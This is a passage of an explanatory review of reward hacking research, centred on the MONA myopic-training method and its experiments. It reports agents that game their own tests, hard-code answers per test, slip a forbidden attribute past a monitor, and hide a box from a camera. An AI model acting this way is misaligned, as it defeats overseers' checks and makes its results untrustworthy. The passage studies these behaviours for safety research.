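*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to adding up the criteria. Training improved its medical policy from 26.6 to 32.1 on rubrics like those used in training, but the policy fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria from physicians, which test whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user. After training, it wrote four times as much. When told only that a baby had a fever, it replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which requires that the advice to seek care not get lost in the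 text.

Length was more a symptom than the cause, since cutting the answers by 42% left the physicians' score unchanged. The paper's explanation is that earning easy points makes up for missing hard ones, as in the drug example, where a response with the wrong dose earned 0.81. Small edits to the untrained model's answers support this. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9.

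The proposed remedy sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the response meets every criterion in it. Suppose a group contains one hard criterion and two easy ones of equal weight. A response that meets only the easy ones would get two thirds of the points if the criteria were scored separately and added up, but it gets none when they are grouped. Each group also has a failure clause, which cancels the group's credit if the response does something harmful, such as delaying urgent care.

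With this reward, the physicians' score was 36.8 instead of 26.0, and the score on the training-style rubrics rose to 35.0. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss, so how the points are combined clearly matters. But the full method recovered only 38%, so Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation may also be right. The damage also depends on the subject, since judges without a rubric preferred the trained policy in writing and everyday dialogue.

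### Judges from the same family

Developers sometimes use the same model, or two models from the same family, to judge answers during training and to evaluate the trained model afterwards. If the training judge favours writing like its own, the evaluator may share that preference. The evidence for this is indirect. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge from the training judge's family measured a smaller loss of quality than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is from a different family. On nearly half of the physicians' criteria, it passed answers from the trained model that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed, compared with about a quarter before training. This could reflect a shared preference in style or shared leniency, and the comparison can't distinguish the two.

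Lee and colleagues' dialogue experiment showed that a shared model doesn't always ruin the result. But their evaluators were people, whose approval did not depend on the judge's preferences.

The usual precaution is to test a policy with judges from other model families. Mahmoud and colleagues counted a new credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it. This rule keeps one model's quirks from deciding the result, but it misses errors that only one or two members flag. They acknowledge that the panel may share some blind spots with the judges it is meant to check.

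## MONA: myopic training with a language model's approval

Stronger judges and better rubrics leave an agent fewer errors to exploit, while MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) limits how far ahead the agent can plan to exploit those that remain. *MONA*, a paper by Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, turns Christiano's idea of approval-directed agents into a training objective and tests it with language models as both agent and judge. Each action's score is its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much it will help later, regardless of what happens afterwards.

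### The objective

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent maximizes its expected return. MONA keeps the immediate reward but replaces all later rewards with the overseer's approval:

π(s) = argmaxₐ [r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)].

Here r_I is the immediate reward, such as points for passing a test, and r_A is the non-myopic approval. With r_I = 0 and r_A = Ĥ(s, a), the rule becomes

π(s) = argmaxₐ Ĥ(s, a),

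which is exactly how a TAMER agent chooses its actions.

TAMER is myopic to avoid counting later consequences twice, while MONA is myopic so that the agent gains nothing by using an early action to spoil the evaluation of a later one. MONA also requires the overseer to judge an action without seeing what it led to, whereas Deep TAMER's Bowling trainers could wait to see how many pins fell.

MONA needs few changes to existing training programs. The researchers collect complete episodes as usual, split them into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward, and run an ordinary learning algorithm on these steps. In both language-model experiments, a single number per step served as both the immediate reward and the approval.

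### Single-step and multi-step reward hacking

In single-step reward hacking, the agent takes one undesired action that receives a high reward, as when a chatbot tells a user what they want to hear. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent follows an undesired strategy that requires at least two steps to get a high return. MONA targets only multi-step reward hacking.

Suppose an agent can begin a task honestly or with a trick that makes the final evaluation easier to pass. The honest start earns an approval of 0.8 and leads to a final reward of 0.5. The trick earns an approval of 0.7 and leads to a final reward of 1. An ordinary agent adds the two, compares 1.3 with 1.7, and learns the trick, while a MONA agent compares only the approvals and starts honestly. This works even if the overseer doesn't recognize the trick, as long as it doesn't rate the trick above the honest start.

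Multi-step hacks are usually harder to detect than single-step ones because there are far more sequences of actions than single actions, early steps can undermine the evaluation of later ones, and a long plan can lead to situations that no person has seen before. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. Go has a perfectly specified reward, so a winning move is good even if nobody understands it. When the reward is imperfect, a high-scoring strategy that nobody understands may be brilliant, or it may have reached a situation where the reward is wrong, and people may not be able to tell which.

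The case for MONA therefore depends on two assumptions, which a blog post accompanying the paper states. One is that single actions are easier to evaluate than long plans. The other is that hacks within one step do less harm, partly because designers can choose steps small enough to have little impact.

### What the agent has reason to control

The paper's main theorem uses a causal influence diagram, in which points represent actions, states and rewards, and arrows run from causes to effects. An agent has a control incentive on a point if it could do better by controlling that point. For a single decision, the agent has this incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision, through the point, to something the agent is maximizing.

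When an ordinary agent chooses its action at step i, it has a control incentive on every state and reward from step i to the end of the episode. A MONA agent has one only on the state, the immediate reward and the approval at step i. The proof is that, although an action affects later states and rewards, under MONA these don't count towards the score for that action, and no arrow in the causal diagram leads from them back to anything that does.

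The result depends on which arrows the diagram includes. If the overseer waits to see later states before approving, an arrow runs from those states to the approval, and the agent again has a reason to control them. The theorem also leaves the agent with an incentive to influence the approval itself, for instance by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well.

Removing an incentive to hack doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. A language model may have goals from earlier training that lead it to pursue a hack MONA never rewarded, or an action that looks good by itself may happen to set up a hack.

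### Improving on an expert

A myopic agent with good approval can do better than the expert whose judgement it relies on. Suppose the overseer knows an expert policy π, and the approval for an action is the return to expect if the expert takes over from the next state. Adding the immediate reward gives Q_π(s, a), the return from taking action a once and then following the expert. MONA picks the action with the highest Q_π. *MONA* proves that, in every state,

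V_MONA(s) ≥ V_π(s),

so the trained policy's expected return is at least as high as the expert's.

For example, suppose a delivery driver always takes the main road from the depot, for a return of 6. Taking a side street and then driving as usual would give 8. An agent that imitates the driver gets 6, while a MONA agent takes the side street. It gets at least 8, because it can improve on the driver's later choices in the same way. This follows from a standard result called the policy improvement theorem. If the expert is already optimal, MONA's policy is optimal too.

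The theorem assumes an exact estimate of the expert's return, which no real overseer has. It also measures return by the reward the designers wrote. If that reward has a flaw that the expert would exploit, the approval will favour actions that help the expert exploit it.

Designers could then treat the improved policy as the new expert, measure its returns and train again. Repeating this is policy iteration, a standard algorithm that ends with a policy fully optimized for the reward, including through any hacks that increase it. MONA's safety therefore depends on using an overseer's forecasts instead of measured returns.

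### An agent that writes its own tests

The first experiment models a situation where developers rely on an agent to help define success. The agent, Gemini 1.5 Flash, reads a programming problem and writes ten tests, each with an input and the correct output. It then writes code to solve the problem, and its score depends on how many of its own tests the code passes.

A fixed copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash judges the tests. A test earns 1 point if its input is valid and its expected output is correct, 0.3 if only one of these holds, and 0 otherwise. The judge averages the points, so a set with five good tests and five with valid inputs but wrong outputs scores 0.65. By design, the score does not depend on whether the tests cover the difficult cases. The test-writing reward counts a tenth as much as the code reward.

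The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. Each problem had 10 to 20 reliable tests that the agent never saw. Gemini was already too good at such problems for training to improve it much, so the prompt told the agent that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution. The researchers believe this prompt affected learning in subtle ways.

The MONA paper trained ten agents with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten with MONA, using the same rewards. The only difference was that ordinary training passed the code reward back to the test-writing step.

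Both kinds of agent made fewer obvious mistakes after 300 to 400 training steps, but the ordinary agents' tests were already narrower. For a problem about capitalizing words in a string, one ordinary agent tested only single words and an empty string, while a MONA agent included whole sentences, single letters and a string of spaces. After about 500 steps, ordinary agents typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. One that was asked to sort a list tested only 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and its code returned the list unchanged. With a penalty of 0.002 per character, this scored 0.016 higher than actually sorting the list, which would have taken eight more characters. Later in training, the ordinary agents' code returned a constant.

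The ordinary agents ended with high scores on their own tests and low scores on the reliable ones. The MONA agents scored lower on their own tests but higher on the reliable ones. They too had tried the trick during training, but training did not reinforce it.

This is clear evidence that passing rewards backwards caused the hack. Scoring each step separately, often called process supervision, did not prevent it in the ordinary agents, which received the same scores.

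It is less clear that the judge's approval taught the MONA agents to write good tests. Ten copies of one trivial, correct test earn full marks from this judge, so even myopic training slightly favours simple tests, which are easier to get right. The MONA agents probably wrote varied tests because Gemini already did so before training, and nothing in training pushed them strongly towards trivial ones.

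### Loan decisions and a forbidden fact

In the second experiment, the agent handles a loan application in two steps. It first writes a summary of the relevant facts, leaving out the applicant's nationality. It then accepts or rejects the application from this summary alone. Another fixed copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash monitors the summary and rates from 0 to 10 how strongly it refers to nationality, which determines a penalty of up to 1. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1.

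The researchers generated the applications so that using nationality would pay. They marked applicants for acceptance if income exceeded expenses and for rejection otherwise, then reversed 30% of these labels at random. Finally, they made every applicant with an "accept" label Welsh and every applicant with a "reject" label English. Cash flow therefore predicts the right answer 70% of the time and nationality 100% of the time. An agent that ignores nationality can earn at most

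0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

per decision on average, while one that uses it can earn 1.

Over five runs per method, the MONA agents reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality. The ordinary agents scored well above that, but the monitor almost never penalized either kind, and the average penalty was below 0.002.

To find out how the ordinary agents got their scores, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, so the correct answer stayed the same. The ordinary agents' scores fell sharply, while the MONA agents' scores did not change. The ordinary agents had learned to get the forbidden information past the monitor in summaries that never openly mentioned it.

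The penalty may not have taught them to hide it. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the sign, so that the agent earned a reward for mentioning nationality, and the result was almost the same. The researchers suspect that Gemini already avoided such mentions before this training, so an indirect route was easier to learn. Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Do models say what they learn?*, found something similar in preliminary work with a 7-billion-parameter model, which learned to decide loan applications entirely by attributes such as nationality or gender but rarely named them in its reasoning.

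If the monitor's score hardly mattered, the approval wasn't guiding the MONA agents' summaries. The summaries stayed neutral because the reward for the loan decision never reached the summary step. The experiment is therefore a good test of myopic optimization, but not of a language model's approval.

### Was the loan hack really multi-step?

An ordinary agent might have written summaries that would sway any reader, in which case it wouldn't need to cooperate with itself in the second step. To check, the researchers gave the agents' summaries to an untrained copy of Gemini and had it make the decisions. They calculated how much of the agent's score was lost:

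(agent's score − untrained model's score) / agent's score.

If an agent earns 0.4 and the untrained model earns 0.2 from the same summaries, the result is 50%. A high result means the agent's own decision-making matters.

MONA agents scored about 50% because they wrote neutral summaries and learned to make good decisions from them. Ordinary agents started low and gradually rose to a similar level. They seem to have first exploited the way Gemini already read summaries, which takes little coordination. Later, they apparently found a better strategy in which the two steps depended on each other.

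In a further experiment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary agents to learn to take turns winning at very low prices. Those agents tried several ways of coordinating but always went back to bidding up to their limits, just as MONA agents did. The researchers blame the complicated training setup. Because the ordinary agents never learned the expected hack, the experiment provides no evidence for or against MONA.

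### When approval depends on outcomes

An overseer's forecasts can be wrong, so it seems sensible to check them against what happens. *MONA* tested this in the loan task by replacing the monitor's approval with a measured result, while keeping training fully myopic. After the agent wrote a summary, a frozen model used it to make the loan decision, and the score for that decision served as the approval for the summary.

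The hacking returned. When the researchers changed the applicants' nationality, the agents' scores changed too.

The frozen model can earn at most 0.4 on average from neutral summaries, but the average can approach 1 if a summary lets nationality influence the model's decision. Since this score is the approval for writing the summary, the agent can raise it within a single step by influencing the frozen model, and no longer has to coordinate with its own later decisions.

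This rules out several popular ways of scoring steps automatically. For example, a designer can estimate how good an intermediate step is by having a model finish the task from there many times and counting how often it succeeds. This is much cheaper than asking people, but it makes the approval depend on outcomes again.

A learned predictor can do the same less visibly. If trainers rate actions only after seeing the results, a model fitted to their ratings learns which actions led to results they liked, including results that fooled them. The model scores new actions without access to their outcomes, but the ratings it was trained on already reflect outcomes. Ngo raised the same problem in 2020, when Rohin Shah suggested letting an overseer watch a whole episode before rating each action.

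### Six ways to build approval

How much approval depends on what the agent achieves is a matter of degree. *MONA* describes six constructions, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

| | Where the approval comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The overseer forecasts how much the action would help if the overseer finished the task | Gives no credit to plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
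| 2 | The overseer forecasts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | Misses good actions whose value the overseer can't see |
| 3 | A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team, makes the forecast | The predictor may foresee a successful hack and simply predict a high score |
| 4 | The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or for real, and uses the resulting score | The agent can steer the overseer into completing a hack |
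| 5 | The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the overseer uses the resulting score | Rewards hacks that work in the simulator |
| 6 | The agent finishes the task for real, and the overseer repeats the calculations of ordinary reinforcement learning | Has no advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning |

The first construction is very restrictive. The second relies on the fact that people can often tell whether a proposed design for a program is promising even when they can't write the program themselves. The researchers expect the second construction to be the right choice in many cases and used it in their main experiments.

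A more accurate forecast can be less safe, for example when it comes from a prediction market. In the loan task, traders who noticed that a summary gave away nationality would correctly predict a high score for the decision. The overseer would see only the market's high forecast and approve the summary. A reader of the *MONA* blog post raised this problem, and one of the researchers agreed that, with a market as overseer, we can no longer say that individual people understand the agent's strategy.

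The fourth construction resembles the loan experiment in which hacking returned, except that the frozen model replaces the overseer. The fifth still has one advantage over training in the real world, because the agent gets no reward for learning a hack that depends on something the simulator leaves out, such as a fault in a particular company's payment system.

A language model that scores an action without seeing what follows fits the second construction, but its scores may still be poor. The lenient judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric experiments also saw only the response they were scoring. The MONA researchers left it to others to compare the constructions in practice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, has begun that comparison with learned approval in the MONA paper's gridworld.

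### Deceiving the judge in one step

A MONA agent is still rewarded for making its current action look as good as possible. In the test-writing task, some agents found a hack that needed no planning. Their code checked which of the ten tests was running and returned the expected answer for each. The penalty on long code made this a poor strategy. Ten branches of 40 characters each would incur a penalty of 0.8, nearly as much as the reward for passing all ten tests. This remedy worked because the researchers could see the hack and knew how to penalize it.

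The same gap would exist with a better judge. An overseer might ask the agent to explain why an action is a good idea before scoring it. The explanation gives the overseer more information, but it also gives the agent another way to persuade the overseer, and *MONA* warns that asking for explanations can make single-step hacking more likely.

Designers can limit the damage by choosing small steps. The paper recommends the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately, as long as it is safely smaller than anything that could do unacceptable harm by itself. For an office assistant, a step might be a single message. For a system far more capable than people, a safe step might be very short, though nobody knows how short.

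Researchers can also let the agent look a few steps ahead, which usually makes it more capable and leaves more room for multi-step hacks. But looking further ahead can also lower the total reward. In an example from *MONA*, an agent that looks one step ahead earns a total of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. Rewards of 1, −10 and 100 on one path and −1, 10 and −100 on the other would produce this result. Looking one step ahead, the agent compares 1 with −1 and takes the first path. Looking two steps ahead, it compares −9 with 9 and takes the second. Because of the same irregularity, *MONA* cannot prove that a shorter horizon always rules out more hacks.

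### Lost performance and when to use MONA

MONA keeps agents from learning strategies that the overseer can't appreciate, including good ones. AlphaGo's famous move would have been difficult or impossible to learn this way, because the best human players thought it was a mistake. MONA agents will also usually score lower than ordinary agents on the reward the designers measure, since only ordinary training maximizes total reward. To see any benefit, designers need an independent check, such as the reliable tests in the coding experiment, and they won't have one for many real tasks.

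The researchers advised against using MONA to train the systems of that time. They thought developers could still detect reward hacking and fix it by changing the reward, and that missed cases would do limited harm. They recommended improving monitoring first and expected MONA to become important once agents find strategies that people can't evaluate.

They made an exception for safety properties where even rare, disguised failures are unacceptable. Training an ordinary agent against a weak monitor can remove the failures the monitor catches and leave the ones it misses, much as a weak antibiotic leaves resistant bacteria. A MONA agent gains nothing by evading the monitor now to get a reward several steps later.

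This advice dates from January 2025, when Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the paper, saw little serious reward hacking in practice. Six months later, in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes described lying and cheating as common in models trained on automatically checked answers.

### Would it work for a general-purpose agent?

One reader asked how MONA would train an agent that uses a computer. The reader worried that if judges rated a trillion small actions without seeing their results, the agent would learn actions that impress the judges and accomplish nothing. Shah took the question to be about an agent less capable than people, and expected such an agent to be somewhat inefficient but still useful. If the overseer wrongly approves of clicking on a restaurant's menu when the task is to book a table, they can see the mistake in the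 history and approve of going back. He also suggested showing the overseer the immediate result of each click, which seemed safe to him and would prevent many simple mistakes.

Another reader asked why the overseer shouldn't simply choose the actions, since training adds nothing if the agent learns only what the overseer would have done. One of the researchers replied that the MONA agents' true performance rose during training in both tasks, so they ended up better than the model they started from. This doesn't answer the question for the coding task, because the prompt had made the agent worse than its judge. The loan task is better evidence, since the agent and judge were the same model without such a handicap. But that agent also learned from correct loan decisions in the dataset, not just from the judge, and nobody directly compared the trained agents with an overseer choosing the actions.

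Byrnes makes a broader objection in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, which he first wrote about an earlier version of the idea and retitled in 2025. He accepts that MONA solves one real problem. Without it, an agent might do something slightly manipulative that nobody notices, get a better result, and become bolder as training reinforces the behaviour. He also accepts that MONA would train agents to propose steps that look better than they are, but agrees that this is less dangerous.

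Byrnes's main complaint is that highly capable AI trained this way might be unable to do anything significant. He also argues that MONA would not stop an agent from acquiring the wrong goals. If the agent can think for hours before proposing a step, training rewards it for planning, inventing strategies and predicting its auditors, and it could use the same skills to pursue a goal that nobody intended. He expects future AI to learn much as human brains do and says that his argument may not apply to language models.

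In his 2025 essay, Byrnes describes ordinary training on human ratings of chatbot answers as similar to MONA, and he thinks this helps limit long-term power-seeking. Shah added in reply that training can only reward a hack that pays off within the period it covers, which is currently short. Another reader expected this period to grow to a year or even ten, because the most valuable tasks need long memory and don't divide easily into small steps. If that is right, the pressure to abandon myopic training will be strongest for long tasks, which also give the most opportunity for multi-step hacking.

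The existing experiments don't show how much performance MONA would lose on such tasks. Both language-model tasks have only two steps, and the researchers designed them so that a hack would be easy to find. When a reader asked for tests on tasks not chosen for this purpose, one of the researchers replied that they had tried more realistic settings but had struggled to get even ordinary multi-step training to work. By then, most of the team had moved on to other projects.

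## Camera Dropbox: exact, noisy and learned approval

MONA's two language-model tasks have only two steps each, so they can't show what happens between fully myopic training and ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers studied that middle range in Camera Dropbox, a gridworld with episodes of up to 50 steps, adapted from a 2015 blog post by Stuart Armstrong. A computer can solve the whole game, so the researchers could give the agent exactly correct approval and then degrade it by a known amount.

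### One box or two

The board has 4 × 4 cells, with a hole in the bottom left corner and two boxes that start somewhere in the four central cells. The agent's job is to push one box into the hole. A camera at the right end of the bottom row points along the row towards the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in.

The programmed reward is 1 for each box in the hole, minus 0.01 per step. A box in the bottom row blocks the camera's view, so the agent can push the other box down the left column into the hole unseen, then push in the blocking box. The researchers also wrote an ideal reward, which they never showed to the agent. It gives 1 for the first box and −1 for each additional box.

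If the honest solution takes 8 steps and the hack takes 16, the programmed reward is 0.92 for the honest solution and 1.84 for the hack. The ideal reward is also 0.92 for the honest solution, but −0.16 for the hack.

The researchers constructed the approval using value iteration, an algorithm that works backwards from later rewards to find the best action in each state. They ran it on the ideal reward, which produced a policy that pushes in exactly one box. The approval for an action is the return this policy would earn from the state the action leads to. The agent did not learn the hack when trained with this approval and a horizon of one step.

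Myopic training removes the incentive to set up the hack but not to finish it. If one box is already in the hole and the other is right beside it, even a myopic agent would push the second box in, because doing so immediately earns a reward of 1. The agent avoids the hack because exact approval steers it away from such positions.

### Longer horizons and noisier approval

*MONA* reports how often the agent failed, behaved as intended or hacked at each horizon, from a single step to the whole episode. With exact approval, hacking became more common as the horizon grew.

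The researchers then simulated a worse overseer by adding normally distributed noise to the approval, with mean 0 and standard deviation ε. Even a little noise should affect a myopic agent. A wasted move adds two steps, one out and one back, so its true value is only 0.02 below the right move's. If the noise is independent for each state, the difference between two noisy values has a standard deviation of ε√2. The wasted move then looks better about 8% of the time with ε = 0.01 and about 44% of the time with ε = 0.1.

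A longer horizon helps because the reward for getting a box into the hole is 1, far more than noise of 0.1. An agent that looks far enough ahead to reach this reward no longer depends on tiny differences in approval. In the experiments, noisier approval required a longer horizon for good performance, but even with a lot of noise, the researchers could find a horizon at which the agent performed well and never hacked.

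Such a horizon exists because the hack takes longer than the honest solution. In the example above, an agent that looks 10 steps ahead can plan for the first box but not for both. At 16 steps it can plan the whole hack.

The researchers also tested an agent without approval. It needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it hacked less than an agent with very noisy approval (ε = 0.9). This may be because random approval sometimes leads the agent to block the camera, after which the rest of the hack is short enough to plan.

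The range of safe horizons depends on how hard the hack is. In a modified game with four translucent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the further ahead it could look without hacking. Larger boards lengthened both the honest solution and the hack, and the overall pattern stayed the same.

In a real task, nobody knows how many steps the shortest hack takes, so *MONA* recommends a conservative estimate, even though these results make a longer horizon look like a reasonable fix for weak approval. The accompanying blog post adds that once the horizon is longer than one step, future rewards and the agent's intermediate actions interact in ways that are hard to predict.

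### Starting from an agent that already hacks

Value iteration works only when a program can list every state, so the researchers repeated the comparison with a neural network trained by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They used exact approval and ran each method ten times. Ordinary PPO learned to block the camera, and MONA learned to push in one box.

To test whether MONA succeeded only because its agents never came across the hack, the researchers started training from a policy that always hacked. Under MONA, the policy unlearned the hack and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as training from scratch had taken. They plot the best of three runs, but all three behaved similarly. This is good evidence that MONA changes what training reinforces, not just what the agent tries.

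### Replacing exact approval with classifiers

Exact approval requires a complete solution to the game, which no overseer of a real task has. Heath, an independent researcher, replaced it with two classifiers fitted to examples. Each example consists of a time step, a state and an action from a recorded episode. One classifier predicts the probability that the agent will behave as intended, and the other the probability that it will hack. The approval is the difference:

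Ĥ(s, a) = P(intended) − P(hacked).

If the classifiers give an action a 0.7 chance of leading to intended behaviour and a 0.2 chance of leading to a hack, its approval is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. This number replaces the game's own reward.

The formula gives success and hacking equal and opposite weights, so an action with a 0.5 probability of success and no risk of hacking also scores 0.5. A designer who considered a hack ten times as important as a success could score the first action 0.7 − 10 × 0.2 = −1.3, far below the second.

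Heath varied the number of examples (512 or 2,048), the horizon (1 or 4 steps) and the length of training. In some versions, Heath also calibrated the classifiers by adjusting their probabilities to match observed frequencies. For example, if only 60% of the cases rated 0.8 turn out as intended, calibration moves 0.8 towards 0.6.

The best run used a calibrated classifier, 512 examples and a horizon of one step. The table compares it with ordinary training and exact approval. Heath took the results for those two from Google DeepMind's released data and did not rerun the experiments.

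| | Ordinary training | Exact approval | Best learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | about 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 | 1,536 |
| Hacked | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Behaved as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Did neither | 0.7% | 0.1% | about 88% |

The agent with learned approval never hacked, but it failed at its task in nearly nine out of ten episodes. Strong hacking did not return in any other run with learned approval, and the usual outcome was failure.

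### Too little training to hack

The first row of the table accounts for much of the rest because, in the paper's words, "an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack". At 50 steps per episode, 1,536 steps is about 31 full episodes, while a million steps is 20,000. Heath's longest runs had 3,072 steps, or about 61 full episodes.

By a rough calculation, one should expect little hacking from such an agent. It got a box into the hole as intended in 11.9% of episodes. If a second box were equally likely to go in, independently of the first, both would go in 0.119² = 1.4% of the time, and the agent would still have to block the camera first.

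The agent's average return of −0.363 under the true objective also suggests that it had learned very little. An episode that fails after 50 steps earns −0.5. If all the failures ran that long, the successful episodes must have averaged about 0.65, which means they took around 35 steps. On a board with 16 cells, that looks more like wandering than a learned route.

The 11.9% figure is probably too favourable. It comes from the best of many runs, most of which used a single random seed, so it may partly reflect luck. Heath also ran parts of the study through sessions with language-model agents, but published the settings, code and logs so that others can check them.

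A fairer comparison would run ordinary training and exact approval for the same 1,536 steps. If ordinary training didn't hack in that time either, the absence of hacking under learned approval would not be evidence of safety. If exact approval already worked well by then, the failures under learned approval would be due to the classifiers.

The classifiers may be part of the problem, along with the short training. Both are logistic, so each adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. Unless the inputs include combinations of state and action, each classifier ranks the possible moves in the same order everywhere on the board. But whether to push left depends on where the box is. The original TAMER's linear model had a similar problem in Bowling.

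The four-step horizon adds another difficulty because the agent adds up approval over several steps. Staying for four steps in states that score 0.5 earns 2, whereas finishing at once earns at most 1 and ends the episode. This small positive circuit may be one reason the best run had a one-step horizon.

Heath acknowledges that longer training could produce a competent agent or bring the hacking back, and that the zero result may reflect a signal too weak to train any coherent policy. Optimizing against a fitted predictor often exposes its errors, as with the reward models that Gao and colleagues studied, but a few dozen episodes involve very little optimization.

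The MONA researchers' unlearning test could help to separate these explanations. The agent starts with a policy that always hacks, and useful approval should teach it to push in one box instead. If the agent stopped doing anything well, the signal would be too weak, and if it kept hacking, the approval would have failed as a safeguard. Nobody appears to have published such a test, or a full-length run with learned approval, since Heath's study appeared in March 2026. The game is small enough that both should take little compute.

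### The need for examples of hacking

A more basic problem is that someone must already be able to recognize the hack, because the second classifier learns from episodes labelled as hacked. Longer runs and better classifiers wouldn't change this. In Camera Dropbox, recognizing the hack is easy because a program can count the boxes in the hole, but MONA is meant for cases where the overseer can't tell that anything is wrong.

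If designers can label hacks reliably, a simpler option is to subtract a penalty for hacking from the reward and use ordinary training. In this game, a penalty of 2 for the second box would reduce the hack's return from 1.84 to −0.16.

If people can label only some hacks, the classifiers may give the others high approval. Suppose an unfamiliar hack produces episodes that look like successes, and people label them that way. The classifiers might then give the hack's first step a 0.8 chance of intended behaviour and a 0.1 chance of hacking. Its approval would be 0.7, higher than the 0.5 for the honest action in the earlier example, so a myopic agent would take it. The error comes from the labels, as it does when trainers rate actions only after seeing the results.

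Exact approval also used inside knowledge, since the researchers computed it from a reward that penalizes the second box. But an overseer who forecasts how much a move helps push one box into the hole doesn't need to have seen the camera trick, because moving a box in front of the camera looks like a detour. Heath's experiments don't include a learned version closer to MONA's purpose. It would fit a model to such forecasts, made before anyone knows how the episode ends, and would need no examples of hacking.
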